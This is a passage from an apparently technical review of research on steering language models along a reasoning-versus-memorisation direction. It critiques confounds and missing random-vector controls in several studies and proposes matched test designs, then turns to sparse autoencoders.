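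That hypothesis is reasonable, but a difference in difficulty would produce the same curves. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are systematically larger than those in the original questions. Suppose a problem takes four calculations, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time with small numbers and 90% of the time with large ones. It solves 81% of the easier problems and 66% of the harder ones. If the only effect of suppressing the direction is to double the model's rate of arithmetic errors, its score falls from 81% to 66% on the easier problems and from 66% to 41% on the harder ones. The drop is much larger on the harder problems, even though this model has memorised nothing.

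GSM-Symbolic also derives from only 100 GSM8K problems, while the GSM8K score apparently covers the whole test set. If those 100 problems are more sensitive to steering than the rest, that alone will make the curves diverge. Restricting the GSM8K score to the same 100 problems would remove this difference but make the score much noisier. The rise on GSM8K at α = −0.05 is small enough that it could easily be chance.

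A leak is an unlikely reason for Mistral's curves to diverge. If Mistral had memorised GSM8K answers, the unsteered model should do better on the original problems than on the variants. In the retest by Długosz and colleagues, it did slightly better on the variants. That comparison is imprecise, but it gives no sign that Mistral relies on remembered answers when it isn't steered.

Looking at the wrong answers would test the hypothesis more directly than accuracy does. A model that recalls the original shrimp problem will tend to give its answer, 45 minutes, to the altered problem, where the correct answer is 51. If steering moves models from recall to inference, a positive α should make this mistake rarer and a negative α should make it more common. A model that is just worse at arithmetic would give many different wrong answers. Hong and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results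 can't distinguish recall from poor arithmetic. Researchers could also search OLMo 2's published training data for GSM8K questions.

A random-direction control would help here too. An experimenter could scale random vectors until they lower GSM8K scores as much as suppressing the direction does, then test the model on GSM-Symbolic. If the random vectors also lower GSM-Symbolic scores more than GSM8K scores, the difference between the benchmarks is not specific to this direction.

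### Choosing the sign in advance

Hong and colleagues steered the reasoning sets one way and the memory sets the other, using labels from GPT-4o to sort the MMLU-Pro questions. The table therefore shows the effect of steering when the type of question is already known. Someone using a model on mixed questions would first need to sort them. The curves for word problems and memory questions suggest that one fixed value of α would improve results on some questions and worsen them on others. Hong and colleagues don't report a score for the whole of MMLU-Pro with a single α.

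Fixing the sign in advance does make this a stronger test of the theory, because the prediction could more easily have failed. If the vector had no systematic effect, about half of the 24 results should have been losses. Instead, 22 are gains and two show no change. The results aren't independent, since they come from four models and each model's results share a vector, but the pattern is still unlikely to be pure luck.

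The pattern doesn't rule out that another vector would have done as well. Tuning α on validation questions fits one number per benchmark, and many vectors might have some setting that helps. For example, a vector that made a model slightly more likely to commit to an option could raise multiple-choice scores. A fair comparison would tune α for random vectors in the same way and count how many of the 24 results improve. It would also help to test both signs of α on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, which produced the study's largest gain (15.5 points, for Gemma) but is missing from the published curves.

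### The 184 wrong answers

In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues took MMLU-Pro questions whose position along the direction contradicted their label, such as a question that GPT-4o had scored as recall but that fell on the reasoning side in Llama 3 8B. For the 184 of these that Llama had answered incorrectly, they steered the model towards the side matching each question's label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers.

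This score could only stay at zero or rise, because all 184 answers were wrong to begin with. If a model replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the other nine options, it would get 11% right, or about 20 questions. A real model would probably do better, because its second choice is often a good one. The rise to 0.21 may therefore be little more than what any disturbance would produce.

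Two additions would make the experiment informative. One is to apply random vectors of the same length to the same 184 questions. The other is to steer the mismatched questions that the model had answered correctly and count how many it now gets wrong. If the theory is right, moving questions to their proper side should fix many wrong answers and introduce few new errors.

The two examples that Hong and colleagues print are also odd evidence for their conclusion. One question asks for the data speed of a 4G network, and the other asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. Before steering, the model reasoned its way to a quarter of the original speed. Afterwards, it correctly answered that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. Both questions were labelled as memory questions, so the successful steering was towards memory. Yet Hong and colleagues take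 the experiment to suggest that reasoning errors come from too little activation of a model's general thinking abilities. The sound-wave example is better evidence that a model can go wrong by calculating when it should recall a principle. That would still support the idea of a balance between reasoning and recall, but it doesn't show steering moving a model from recall to inference.

### Answers of at most 200 tokens

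Hong and colleagues limited each of the models' answers to 200 tokens. A solution that exceeds the limit probably counts as wrong, even if every step is correct, because it never reaches its final answer. Base models are especially likely to exceed it, since they have not been trained to answer concisely and have only the worked examples in the prompt as a guide to what an answer should look like.

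Steering could therefore raise scores by making answers shorter, or by making the model follow the format of the examples more closely. This would fit with scores rising much more on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, because college-level questions often need more working than grade-school problems. The same solution also reaches the token limit sooner in some MGSM languages, because many models split scripts such as Bengali into far more tokens than English.

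The limit could also have made the effect of steering look smaller than it is, because a model pushed towards reasoning might write out more steps and have some of its longer solutions cut off. The limit's influence would be easy to check by raising it to 1,000 tokens and reporting how often the model reaches a final answer with and without steering. If steering mainly increases the share of finished answers, and accuracy among them stays the same, the gain has little to do with inference.

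PopQA counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the output, so a model that mentions several candidates in its 200 tokens has more chances to be right than a model that names only one. The gains on PopQA are only 0.8 to 2.2 points, and a slight increase in the number of names would be enough to explain them without any improvement in recall.

### Idioms in 18 languages

The most detailed independent use of the method comes from research on idioms. Idioms are useful for studying the balance between recall and reasoning because a reader can either remember what a phrase like "kick the bucket" means or work it out from the context. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and wrote multiple-choice questions about them for *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Some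 of their tasks test recall by giving only the idiom and asking for its meaning. Others add a sentence or dialogue, and sometimes an English definition.

They used Hong and colleagues' method to compute directions for two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They derived one version of the direction from MMLU-Pro questions and another from the idiom questions. They set α to 0.1 or −0.1, tried every second layer from layer 3 upwards, and reported the best layer for each combination of language, task, sign and vector. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

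| Model | Source of the direction | Push towards memory | Push towards reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Idiom questions | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | Idiom questions | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.78 | 0.41 |

When Almheiri and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital text exists in them, the gains ranged from 0.14 to 1.26 points. The largest gains were mostly in languages with little text, where the models had the most room to improve.

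Pushing towards memory beat pushing towards reasoning in all four rows, but it is more striking that both pushes helped. If the direction trades recall against reasoning, and pushing one way helps on a task, then pushing the other way should hurt. For example, when Qwen3 was asked for the meaning of an idiom without context, its accuracy in the low-resource languages was 43.4%. Pushing towards memory with the MMLU-Pro vector raised this to 45.0%, and pushing towards reasoning raised it to 44.8%.

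Almheiri and colleagues suggest that recall and reasoning can't be cleanly separated in this task. On their account, a model retrieves possible meanings and then uses the context to choose among them, so strengthening either step can help. This explanation is plausible for idioms in context, but less so for questions that give the idiom alone, where the model has no context to reason from.

A simpler explanation is the way they chose layers. They tried 15 layers in Llama and 17 in Qwen3, and the best of that many will usually show a gain even if steering changes answers at random. Suppose a task has 200 questions, and the net effect at each layer varies around zero by about one question, or half a point. If the layers varied independently, the best of 15 would show an average gain of about 0.9 points. Real layers aren't fully independent, so the gain would be somewhat smaller, but still comparable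 to those in the table. Random changes would also produce losses at the worst layers, and the worst layer did lower accuracy by 0.88 points on average, and by 6.67 points in the most extreme case.

This explanation assumes that the same questions were used to choose the layer and to compute the final score. Some captions in the study mention a separate validation set, but the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of all the questions in a language. That leaves no questions for validation, so the overlap seems likely. On the Japanese dialogues, for example, Qwen3 went from 161 correct answers out of 224 to 162 with the memory push and 163 with the reasoning push. Some of these comparisons therefore depend on a difference of only one or two answers.

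Layer 3 was most often the best layer in both models, which is surprisingly early given that Hong and colleagues found that reasoning and memory questions separate most clearly in the middle layers. The MMLU-Pro vectors and the idiom vectors tended to work best at similar layers, from which Almheiri and colleagues infer that both act on a shared mechanism for balancing memory and reasoning. Alternatively, adding a vector at an early layer may simply do the least damage. Testing random vectors could distinguish these explanations, since a shared mechanism for reasoning should not make random vectors work best at the same layers.

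An informal replication on a small Llama 3.2 model reported more impressive results. With steering at its best layer, the model beat its instruction-tuned version on MMLU-Pro reasoning questions and came close to a reasoning-trained model. But these results justify little beyond a more careful test, because the reasoning-trained model scored only 23%, and the experiment covered no other benchmark and had no random-direction control.

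### Steering only when a model seems to recall

If the right push depends on the question, a model needs some way to tell which questions call for it. Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposes a method called Dynamic Mode Steering, which uses a probe to estimate how much a model is relying on memorisation and adjusts the push to match. The formula is

h′ = h + α · m · v/‖v‖

Here v is the difference in means between generalising and memorising examples, and m is the probe's estimate of how much the model relies on memory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Steering is therefore close to zero on questions the model already seems to reason about and at full strength on those it seems to answer from memory. Because v has length one before scaling, Zhang's chosen strength, α = 1.4, isn't comparable with the values from Hong and colleagues.

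Zhang labelled the training examples by having the model answer each prompt many times and measuring how much the answers differed. Zhang counted nearly identical answers to a prompt meant to trigger recall as memorisation, and varied answers to a prompt that called for several steps of reasoning as generalisation. The next table compares the resulting method with ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

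| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.1 → 68.3 | 81.5 → 86.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 85.3 → 87.5 | 92.4 → 94.2 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 55.4 → 61.8 | 68.9 → 74.3 |

These gains are larger and more consistent than most in the earlier study, and the larger model improves almost as much as the smaller one. The method also beat contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with those of a weaker model. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding reached 64.5% with the 8B model and 83.1% with the 70B model.

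The design makes the gain on GSM8K puzzling, though. Zhang took the generalising examples from GSM8K and the memorising examples from TruthfulQA, then tested on the same two benchmarks. The probe has therefore mainly learned to tell maths problems from questions about popular misconceptions. Its estimate of reliance on memory should be low for new GSM8K problems, so they should receive almost no steering. Yet GSM8K improved by 6.2 points in the smaller model, about as much as TruthfulQA. Perhaps the estimate rises at some points while the model writes its solution, or is often high on new GSM8K problems. Zhang doesn't report the estimates on the test questions, so it isn't clear how much steering these problems received.

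The improvement on TruthfulQA is easier to reconcile with the method, but it isn't a move from recall to inference. In one of Zhang's examples, the model first answers that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis. With steering, it answers that the medical consensus is otherwise. The model can't deduce that from the question, so it has to recall what the evidence shows. Steering has usefully replaced a common false belief with a less common true one, but both answers come from memory.

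The labels have a related weakness. A model may give nearly the same answer 50 times because it has memorised a passage, or because the answer is short and the model is confident. Its solutions to a maths problem may differ a lot because it phrases the same steps differently. The labels probably depend partly on answer length, since longer answers leave more room to vary the wording.

Zhang chose the layer by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. The two prompts usually differ in one detail, so that a change in the output can be attributed to it. Zhang instead describes copying activations from a maths problem into a question about a misconception and looking for the layer at which the answer becomes correct. There is no obvious reason for a maths problem's activation to contain the correct answer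 to a question about knuckles. At most, the copied activation could shift the model's general approach, and random activations might do the same.

The comparison with other decoding methods shows that the technique may be useful in practice, but none of those methods adds a vector to the activations. Zhang does not test a random vector scaled by the same probe, which would show whether the chosen direction matters, or the chosen direction added at a constant strength, which would show whether the probe matters. Scores did peak at a moderate steering strength and fall beyond it.

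The unsteered baselines differ between studies by more than steering adds. Zhang's Llama 3 8B scored 62.1% on GSM8K without steering, nine points above the steered Llama 3 8B of Hong and colleagues. Zhang doesn't specify whether this was the base or the instruction-tuned version. A difference in version, prompt or answer length limit could explain much of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a better evaluation set-up might produce some of the gains that Hong and colleagues got from steering.

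### Larger and reasoning-trained models

The 70B model in Zhang's study is the largest in this line of work, and it is small by the standards of 2026. Hong and colleagues studied small models and questions with short answers, and they say it is unclear whether their direction would help with deliberate methods such as chain of thought. A model that already writes out its reasoning may gain less from being steered along that direction.

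Another question is whether a direction from a base model still applies after reasoning training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a public version that other developers had trained on maths problems using GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each problem several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average. For each of the 28 layers in both models, Nabi computed the difference in means between 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual questions.

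A linear classifier could separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly in both versions of the model, but the direction had rotated. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Adding the old vector, scaled to length one, to the trained model would therefore move the activation only 0.45 units along the new direction and 0.89 units at right angles to it.

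Nabi ran no steering experiments, so we don't know whether the old vector still works or whether the new one does. The rotation may also have causes besides GRPO, because Nabi didn't train the second model and so couldn't hold everything else fixed. Even so, anyone who wants to steer a reasoning-trained model should probably recompute the direction for that model.

The same concern applies to using the direction during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) introduces DiRL, which extracts a direction between reasoning and memorisation from a model and uses it to adjust the rewards in GRPO. Answers get extra reward for exploration that the direction associates with reasoning. According to Nabi, DiRL computes the direction once and keeps it fixed, so the model's own direction could drift away from it during training. This drift wouldn't necessarily make DiRL fail, and Nabi doesn't test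 its performance. Even if DiRL succeeded, that would be weak evidence about steering, because DiRL changes the model's weights and the trained model runs without an added vector.

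## Does the direction track reasoning or the form of the question?

The direction tracks the form of the question at least in part, and no published experiment shows how much of it, if any, tracks reasoning. In the sets that Hong and colleagues used, the reasoning questions also tend to be longer, contain more numbers, cover different subjects and come mostly from different benchmarks. A direction computed as a difference in means includes all these differences, so any of them could be a confound that explains the result instead of reasoning.

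A small example shows how a confound can dominate the vector. Suppose a model's activations have only two components. The first is 4 if the question contains numbers and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the question needs inference and 0 otherwise. A typical word problem is then (4, 1) and a typical trivia question is (0, 0), so their difference, r, is (4, 1).

| Question | Activation | Projection on r |
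|---|---|---|
| Word problem, with figures and inference | (4, 1) | 4.12 |
| Factual question that mentions figures | (4, 0) | 3.88 |
| Midpoint between the two sets | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 |
| Argument in words, without figures | (0, 1) | 0.24 |
| Trivia question | (0, 0) | 0 |

This model represents the need for inference, and r separates word problems from trivia perfectly. But the factual question falls on the reasoning side of r, and the argument in words falls on the memory side. Separating the original sets cleanly would not reveal this mistake. To find it, researchers need questions that either contain numbers or require inference, but not both.

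### Points for numbers

In Hong and colleagues' study, the confound with numbers is partly built into the labels. GPT-4o's instructions for scoring the MMLU-Pro questions included these adjustments:

| Feature of the question | Change in score |
|---|---|
| It contains numerical values or percentages | +0.5 |
| It requires a calculation | +0.3 for each step |
| It requires a unit conversion | +0.2 |
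| Its answer appears word for word in science textbooks | −0.4 |

A question with numbers starts at a score of 0.5, the threshold for the reasoning set, and a single calculation raises it to 0.8. A deduction in words adds nothing to the score, although the instructions include deductions in their definition of a score of 1. The instructions also place "the inference of humanities knowledge" at the bottom of the scale, with pure recall.

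One example in the instructions is a legal question about whether an injured neighbour can recover damages from the owner of an apartment building. According to the accompanying note, the question requires several steps of reasoning, but its score is 0.35, which puts it in the memory set. If GPT-4o followed this example, some MMLU-Pro questions that require reasoning went into the average that Hong and colleagues subtract. The vector would then represent numerical problem-solving minus a mixture of facts and verbal reasoning, and whatever numerical and verbal reasoning have in common would partly cancel.

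GPT-4o may not have applied the points mechanically. All the adjustments are multiples of 0.1, so no combination of them gives the legal question's score of 0.35 or another example's 0.95. GPT-4o may have used its general judgement to score some verbal arguments above 0.5. Counting the questions without figures in the reasoning half would show how serious the problem is.

The scoring also affects the correlations between the scores and the projections, because the presence of figures alone accounts for half the scale. If half the questions contained figures and all of these outscored the rest, a direction that detected only figures would already reach the correlation of 0.75 that comes from sorting questions into two halves. Hong and colleagues could remove most of this effect by calculating the correlation separately for questions with and without figures. A high correlation among the questions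 without figures would be good evidence that the direction reflects more than their presence.

### What varied subjects and languages rule out

In response to the objection that the direction tracks superficial wording, Hong and colleagues say that one vector separates every reasoning subset from every memory subset, across answer formats, languages and subjects as different as physics and history.

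This reply deals well with some confounds and hardly at all with others.

| Confound | Could it explain the separation by itself? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Language | No | Both sets contain English and Chinese |
| Answer format | No | Both sets contain multiple-choice and open-ended questions |
| Source | Not within MMLU-Pro | The same benchmark supplies questions to both sets |
| Subject | Probably not | MMLU-Pro questions group by label across subjects |
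| Length | Possibly | Hong and colleagues did not match the sets for length |
| Figures | Possibly | Word problems nearly always contain them, and the scoring rewards them |

The comparison of physics with history is weaker than it looks because, under the scoring instructions, a history question is much more likely to count as reasoning if it includes dates or quantities. The history questions that group with physics may therefore be the ones with the most numbers.

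Several confounds could also act together. Question length might account for most of the separation between GSM8K and PopQA, while the presence of numbers might separate the two halves of MMLU-Pro. A single vector can encode both differences, so showing that no single confound fully explains the direction doesn't rule out a combination of them.

The best evidence against a purely superficial direction is still the steering result on GSM-Symbolic, which a difference in difficulty could also explain.

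### How well length and vocabulary do alone

Nabi measured two of the confounds directly in Qwen3 0.6B using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Nabi first compared MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with PopQA, a trivia benchmark. Length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.994, so a classifier that only counted tokens would have looked like an excellent detector of reasoning. Pairing each maths problem with a factual question of almost the same length removed this confound but left only 20 questions. Nabi then added GSM8K to the reasoning questions and TriviaQA to the factual ones, and matched the length distributions more loosely. This gave 400 questions, on which length alone had an AUC of 0.66.

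Vocabulary was much harder to remove. A classifier that used only the words in each question, not their order, had an AUC of 0.991 on the matched set and labelled 96.0% of questions correctly. The difference in means had an AUC of 1.000 and labelled 99.75% correctly. It made 1 mistake in 400 questions, while the word-based classifier made 16.

Nabi takes the gap as a sign that the activations carry more information than the words alone, but warns that the labels are still tied to vocabulary and subject. The extra information could be about topic rather than reasoning. The word-based classifier learned from only 320 questions at a time and couldn't use any word that wasn't in them. A language model has learned from far more text which words are similar, so it could recognise the topic of the other 15 questions more easily.

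The results for individual layers suggest the same thing. The difference in means already had an AUC of about 0.992 in the earliest layers, almost the same as the word-based classifier's. The model has done little processing by then, so it is unlikely to have worked out how to solve the problem. Separation became perfect in later layers, but there was almost no room left for improvement, so these questions can't show whether the later layers add anything about reasoning.

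Nabi also found that one direction separated the questions as well as a probe that could use all 1,024 numbers in the activation. The distinction could still depend on several cues, such as length, topic and format, although Nabi argues that the full probe should then have done better. A difference in means adds the cues together, so one direction can use them all. In the example above, a projection on r = (4, 1) uses both figures and inference. The full probe also has no room to do better when the classes are this easy to separate.

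The probe's direction differed from the difference in means by roughly 40 degrees in the middle layers, although each separated the questions almost perfectly. Many directions can evidently separate these questions, so separating them well doesn't show that a direction is the one for reasoning.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

A study of different kinds of reasoning ran into the same problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3 14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. They took 250 questions of each kind, each from a different benchmark:

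| Kind of reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI, choosing an explanation | 2 | 91.2% |

With the model's thinking mode off, a probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But all the deductive questions came from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would do just as well. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%. The reasoning probe remained nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues compared only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options wasn't the only cue.

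Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They used a regression to predict each activation from the question's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

That conclusion is too strong, because in this design the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same variable. If μ_b is the average activation for benchmark b, the regression's best prediction from the benchmark alone is μ_b. Subtracting it from every activation h(x) leaves h(x) − μ_b, and the average of this over the benchmark is

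μ_b − μ_b = 0

Subtracting the benchmark gives all three groups the same average, which leaves a linear probe with essentially nothing to separate them by. The subtraction would erase the signal even if the benchmarks were worded identically and differed only in the reasoning they required.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove information about reasoning, and they suggest removing only the option count and response length in future work. They showed that an experiment with one benchmark per category can't separate reasoning from format, a limitation that applies to all of Hong and colleagues' benchmarks except MMLU-Pro. This doesn't mean that the model represents only format.

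#### A small steering test with random vectors

Sahoo and colleagues also ran the random-direction control that the main studies of steering between recall and reasoning lack. They steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another on at most 15 questions that it had answered incorrectly. Accuracy rose to 40.0%, against an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same length. With 15 questions, that is 6 correct answers against an average of about 4.8.

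Of the 20 random vectors, 5 did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. The test therefore did not distinguish the steering from a random disturbance, but it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. With 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen vector had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

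Steering with random vectors corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers, about what the model would achieve by picking at random from the three remaining options of a four-option question. This supports the suspicion that some of the 184 wrong answers in Hong and colleagues' case study would have become correct under any disturbance, though chance corrections should be rarer there because the questions had more options.

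None of this tests reasoning against recall, since all three benchmarks are meant to require reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written answers with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind only 42.5% of the time. They infer that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three. This fits Hong and colleagues' theory, since a model with one general mode of reasoning would behave this way. However, the comparison is crude because it depends on a few handwritten descriptions and on how the model itself represents them.

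### Retrieval and computation within one subject

Comparing questions within a single subject removes one of the confounds. In 2026, Ramdan reported a direction that separates retrieval from computation within subjects such as physics and geography, with AUCs of 0.996 to 1.000. Ramdan tested twelve models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 30 billion parameters, a wider range than in any of the other studies. The separation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

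Reasoning and recall questions on the same subject still differ in other ways. Physics questions that require a computation usually contain numbers, unlike most that ask for a definition. Ramdan's abstract doesn't mention matching the questions for numbers, length or wording. Without such matching, a direction that only detects numbers should also separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

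A model with 70 million parameters can solve very few physics problems. If retrieval and computation questions are as easy to separate in such a model as in a much larger one, the direction probably reflects what a question asks for, whether or not the model can do the computation.

Ramdan also found that the direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This helps to rule out difficulty as the explanation. If computation questions stood out only because the models found them hard, the two directions should overlap. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* supports a similar distinction. It found that a false answer based on a learned association looks much like a true recalled fact inside the model, and that activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. So a model could well have a signal for recall that is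 separate from whether the recalled answer is true.

Ramdan's most interesting result is that the direction separated reasoning errors from factual errors on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with an AUC of 0.878 to 0.951. If the errors were labelled correctly, this is evidence that the direction tracks what the model does. But mistakes are more likely to be reasoning errors on questions full of figures than on questions about a date or a name, so a direction that tracks only the form of the question could also separate the two kinds of error well. Comparing errors of both kinds, such as a misremembered formula and an algebra mistake, on similar questions would distinguish between these explanations.

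A vector that scores well within one subject should also be tested on others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) illustrates the risk in a study of a different topic, how models judge the evidence in sources. Within a single domain, a probe detected an impossible confidence interval in an OLMo model with an AUC of 0.995. When probes had to transfer between domains while the model was combining sources, their AUCs were only 0.52 to 0.56. Ramdan describes a single direction for all subjects, which would avoid this problem if it was computed without the subjects it was tested on.

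### A direction for form can change answers too

Steering does not settle whether the direction tracks reasoning or the form of the question, because a vector that records only the form can still affect the answer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) provides a clear example in language models that have learned facts stated in sentences but often can't retrieve them when the request takes another form, such as a list.

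The experimenters built a direction from prompts that ended in "is" and otherwise identical prompts that ended in a colon. They used a placeholder instead of a real relation, as in "The value of {c} is" and "The value of {c}:", so the difference contained no information about any capital city. Adding this direction still raised accuracy at retrieving capitals in list form from 0.000 to 0.921. For sentences ending in a colon, accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.983. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which could already retrieve many of the facts from a list, accuracy rose from 0.603 to 0.993.

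The direction also transferred between subjects. One derived from capitals worked almost as well for years of birth, and vice versa. Hong and colleagues give generality across subjects as one of their main reasons for thinking that their vector represents reasoning, but here a vector for the difference between a verb and a colon is just as general.

These models failed in an unusually clear-cut way, and the gains are far larger than any from steering towards reasoning. The example shows that a vector can substantially improve answers across subjects by changing how a model treats the wording of a request, but it can't show that Hong and colleagues' gains come from form. A vector could likewise raise maths scores by making a model treat a question more like a typical word problem, without changing how well it reasons.

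### Building a matched test

Distinguishing reasoning from form requires pairs of questions that are alike in everything except the need for inference. Consider these two:

- Apollo 11 flew in 1969 and Apollo 17 in 1972. How many astronauts did each carry?
- Apollo 11 flew in 1969 and Apollo 17 in 1972. How many years separated the two?

Both questions have the same names, figures, word count and answer (3). The astronaut question requires recalling a fact, and the year question requires subtraction.

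Researchers could test Hong and colleagues' existing vector on such pairs by recording how often the inference question projects further along the vector than its partner does. If the vector tracks only length, subject or the presence of figures, this should happen about half the time. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error at 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence that the vector tracks something besides these features.

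Few such pairs exist in current benchmarks, as Nabi's 20 matched questions suggest, so researchers would have to write them. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) used a GPT-based pipeline to write pairs of recall and reasoning prompts from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents. This keeps the entities constant, but the labels need checking. A question meant to take two steps, from Paris to France and from France to Europe, may need only one, because a model has probably also stored the fact that Paris is in Europe.

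Questions from a reasoning subject may need only recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The topic is logic, but a model can answer by recalling a definition. The label therefore has to depend on what each question needs, and the simplest check is whether someone who had memorised the relevant facts would still need to reason to answer it.

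#### Crossing form with inference

The Apollo questions still differ in their last few words. If every inference question asked what "separated" two things, a new direction computed from the pairs could reflect that word rather than the need for inference. Varying the wording independently of whether inference is needed prevents this. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of design for logical arguments, combining 2 vocabularies, 48 contents, 14 families of templates and 8 forms of argument into 10,752 items.

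The design is based on conditional arguments. "If it rains, the match stops" and "it rains" together imply that the match stops. The same rule and "the match stops" don't imply that it rains. The two arguments use the same words, but only the first is valid. The design combines every form of argument with every content and template, so a probe can't identify the form from the topic or the template. Some of the tests also use content left out of the fitting.

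A similar design for recall and inference could start from four kinds of question:

| | Answer probably stored | Answer needs working out |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a sum | What is 12 × 12? | What is 17 × 13? |
| Looks like trivia | What is the capital of Peru? | Which capital comes first alphabetically, Peru's or Chile's? |

A direction for form should separate the rows, and a direction for reasoning should separate the columns. Let S and T stand for sums and trivia, and I and R for inference and recall. The matched direction is

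r_matched = ½[(μ_SI − μ_SR) + (μ_TI − μ_TR)]

Each difference compares questions of the same form, so form cancels. With the numbers from the earlier example, r_matched = ½[((4, 1) − (4, 0)) + ((0, 1) − (0, 0))] = (0, 1), which represents only the need for inference. The cosine similarity between this vector and the original, (4, 1), is 0.24. Measuring this similarity in a real model would indicate how much of Hong and colleagues' vector concerns inference.

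Averaging the rows instead of the columns gives a direction for form, which is (4, 0) in the example. An experimenter could then steer with the matched vector, the form vector and random vectors, all scaled to the same length, and test them on questions from templates that weren't used to compute any of the vectors. If the form vector raises scores on inference questions as much as the matched vector does, the gains don't depend on reasoning. If only the matched vector raises them, the case for a reasoning direction becomes much stronger.

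#### Keeping the question the same

Even these questions may differ in difficulty, since 17 × 13 is harder than 12 × 12. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by comparing activations within a single question. It sorts activations from the model's chain of thought by whether they produce the correct answer when inserted into a prompt that asks for the answer directly. The successful and unsuccessful activations come from the same chain and layer, so the form of the question can't account for the difference between their averages. However, this contrast isolates progress towards a solution rather than the choice between working out an answer and remembering it.

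An experimenter could isolate that choice by generating several hundred altered word problems, picking half of them at random, and training a model on their answers until it has memorised them. The two halves would have the same form, subject and difficulty on average, but the model could recall the answers to only one half. The experimenter would then recompute Hong and colleagues' direction for the trained model. If the direction tracks how the model reaches its answer, the memorised problems should fall closer to the memory side. If it tracks the form of the question, the two halves should have the same average projection.

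## Can one internal feature make a model start reasoning?

Steering one internal feature can make some models start writing out their reasoning. Researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into simpler parts. In two Llama models, steering a feature only while the model chose its first word made it write short worked solutions instead of bare answers. Scores on grade-school maths rose by more than 40 percentage points. It is much less clear that steering changes any calculation inside the model, since writing out the steps could explain the whole gain.

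### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on a language model's activations without changing the language model itself. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, plus a constant. Each item in the dictionary is a feature, and its entry in z is the feature's level. If the directions have length one, training minimises

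‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance penalises an inaccurate copy, the sum penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. A Top-K SAE drops the sum and keeps only the K largest levels.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each activation has 4,096 numbers. The SAE represents it with about 85 of its 65,536 features, which reproduces 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

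Researchers expect these features to separate properties better than an averaged direction does. They base this on the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, but only a few are present at once. An SAE could then represent "contains figures" and "needs inference" as separate features, whereas a difference in means adds them together. An experimenter could steer one without changing the other.

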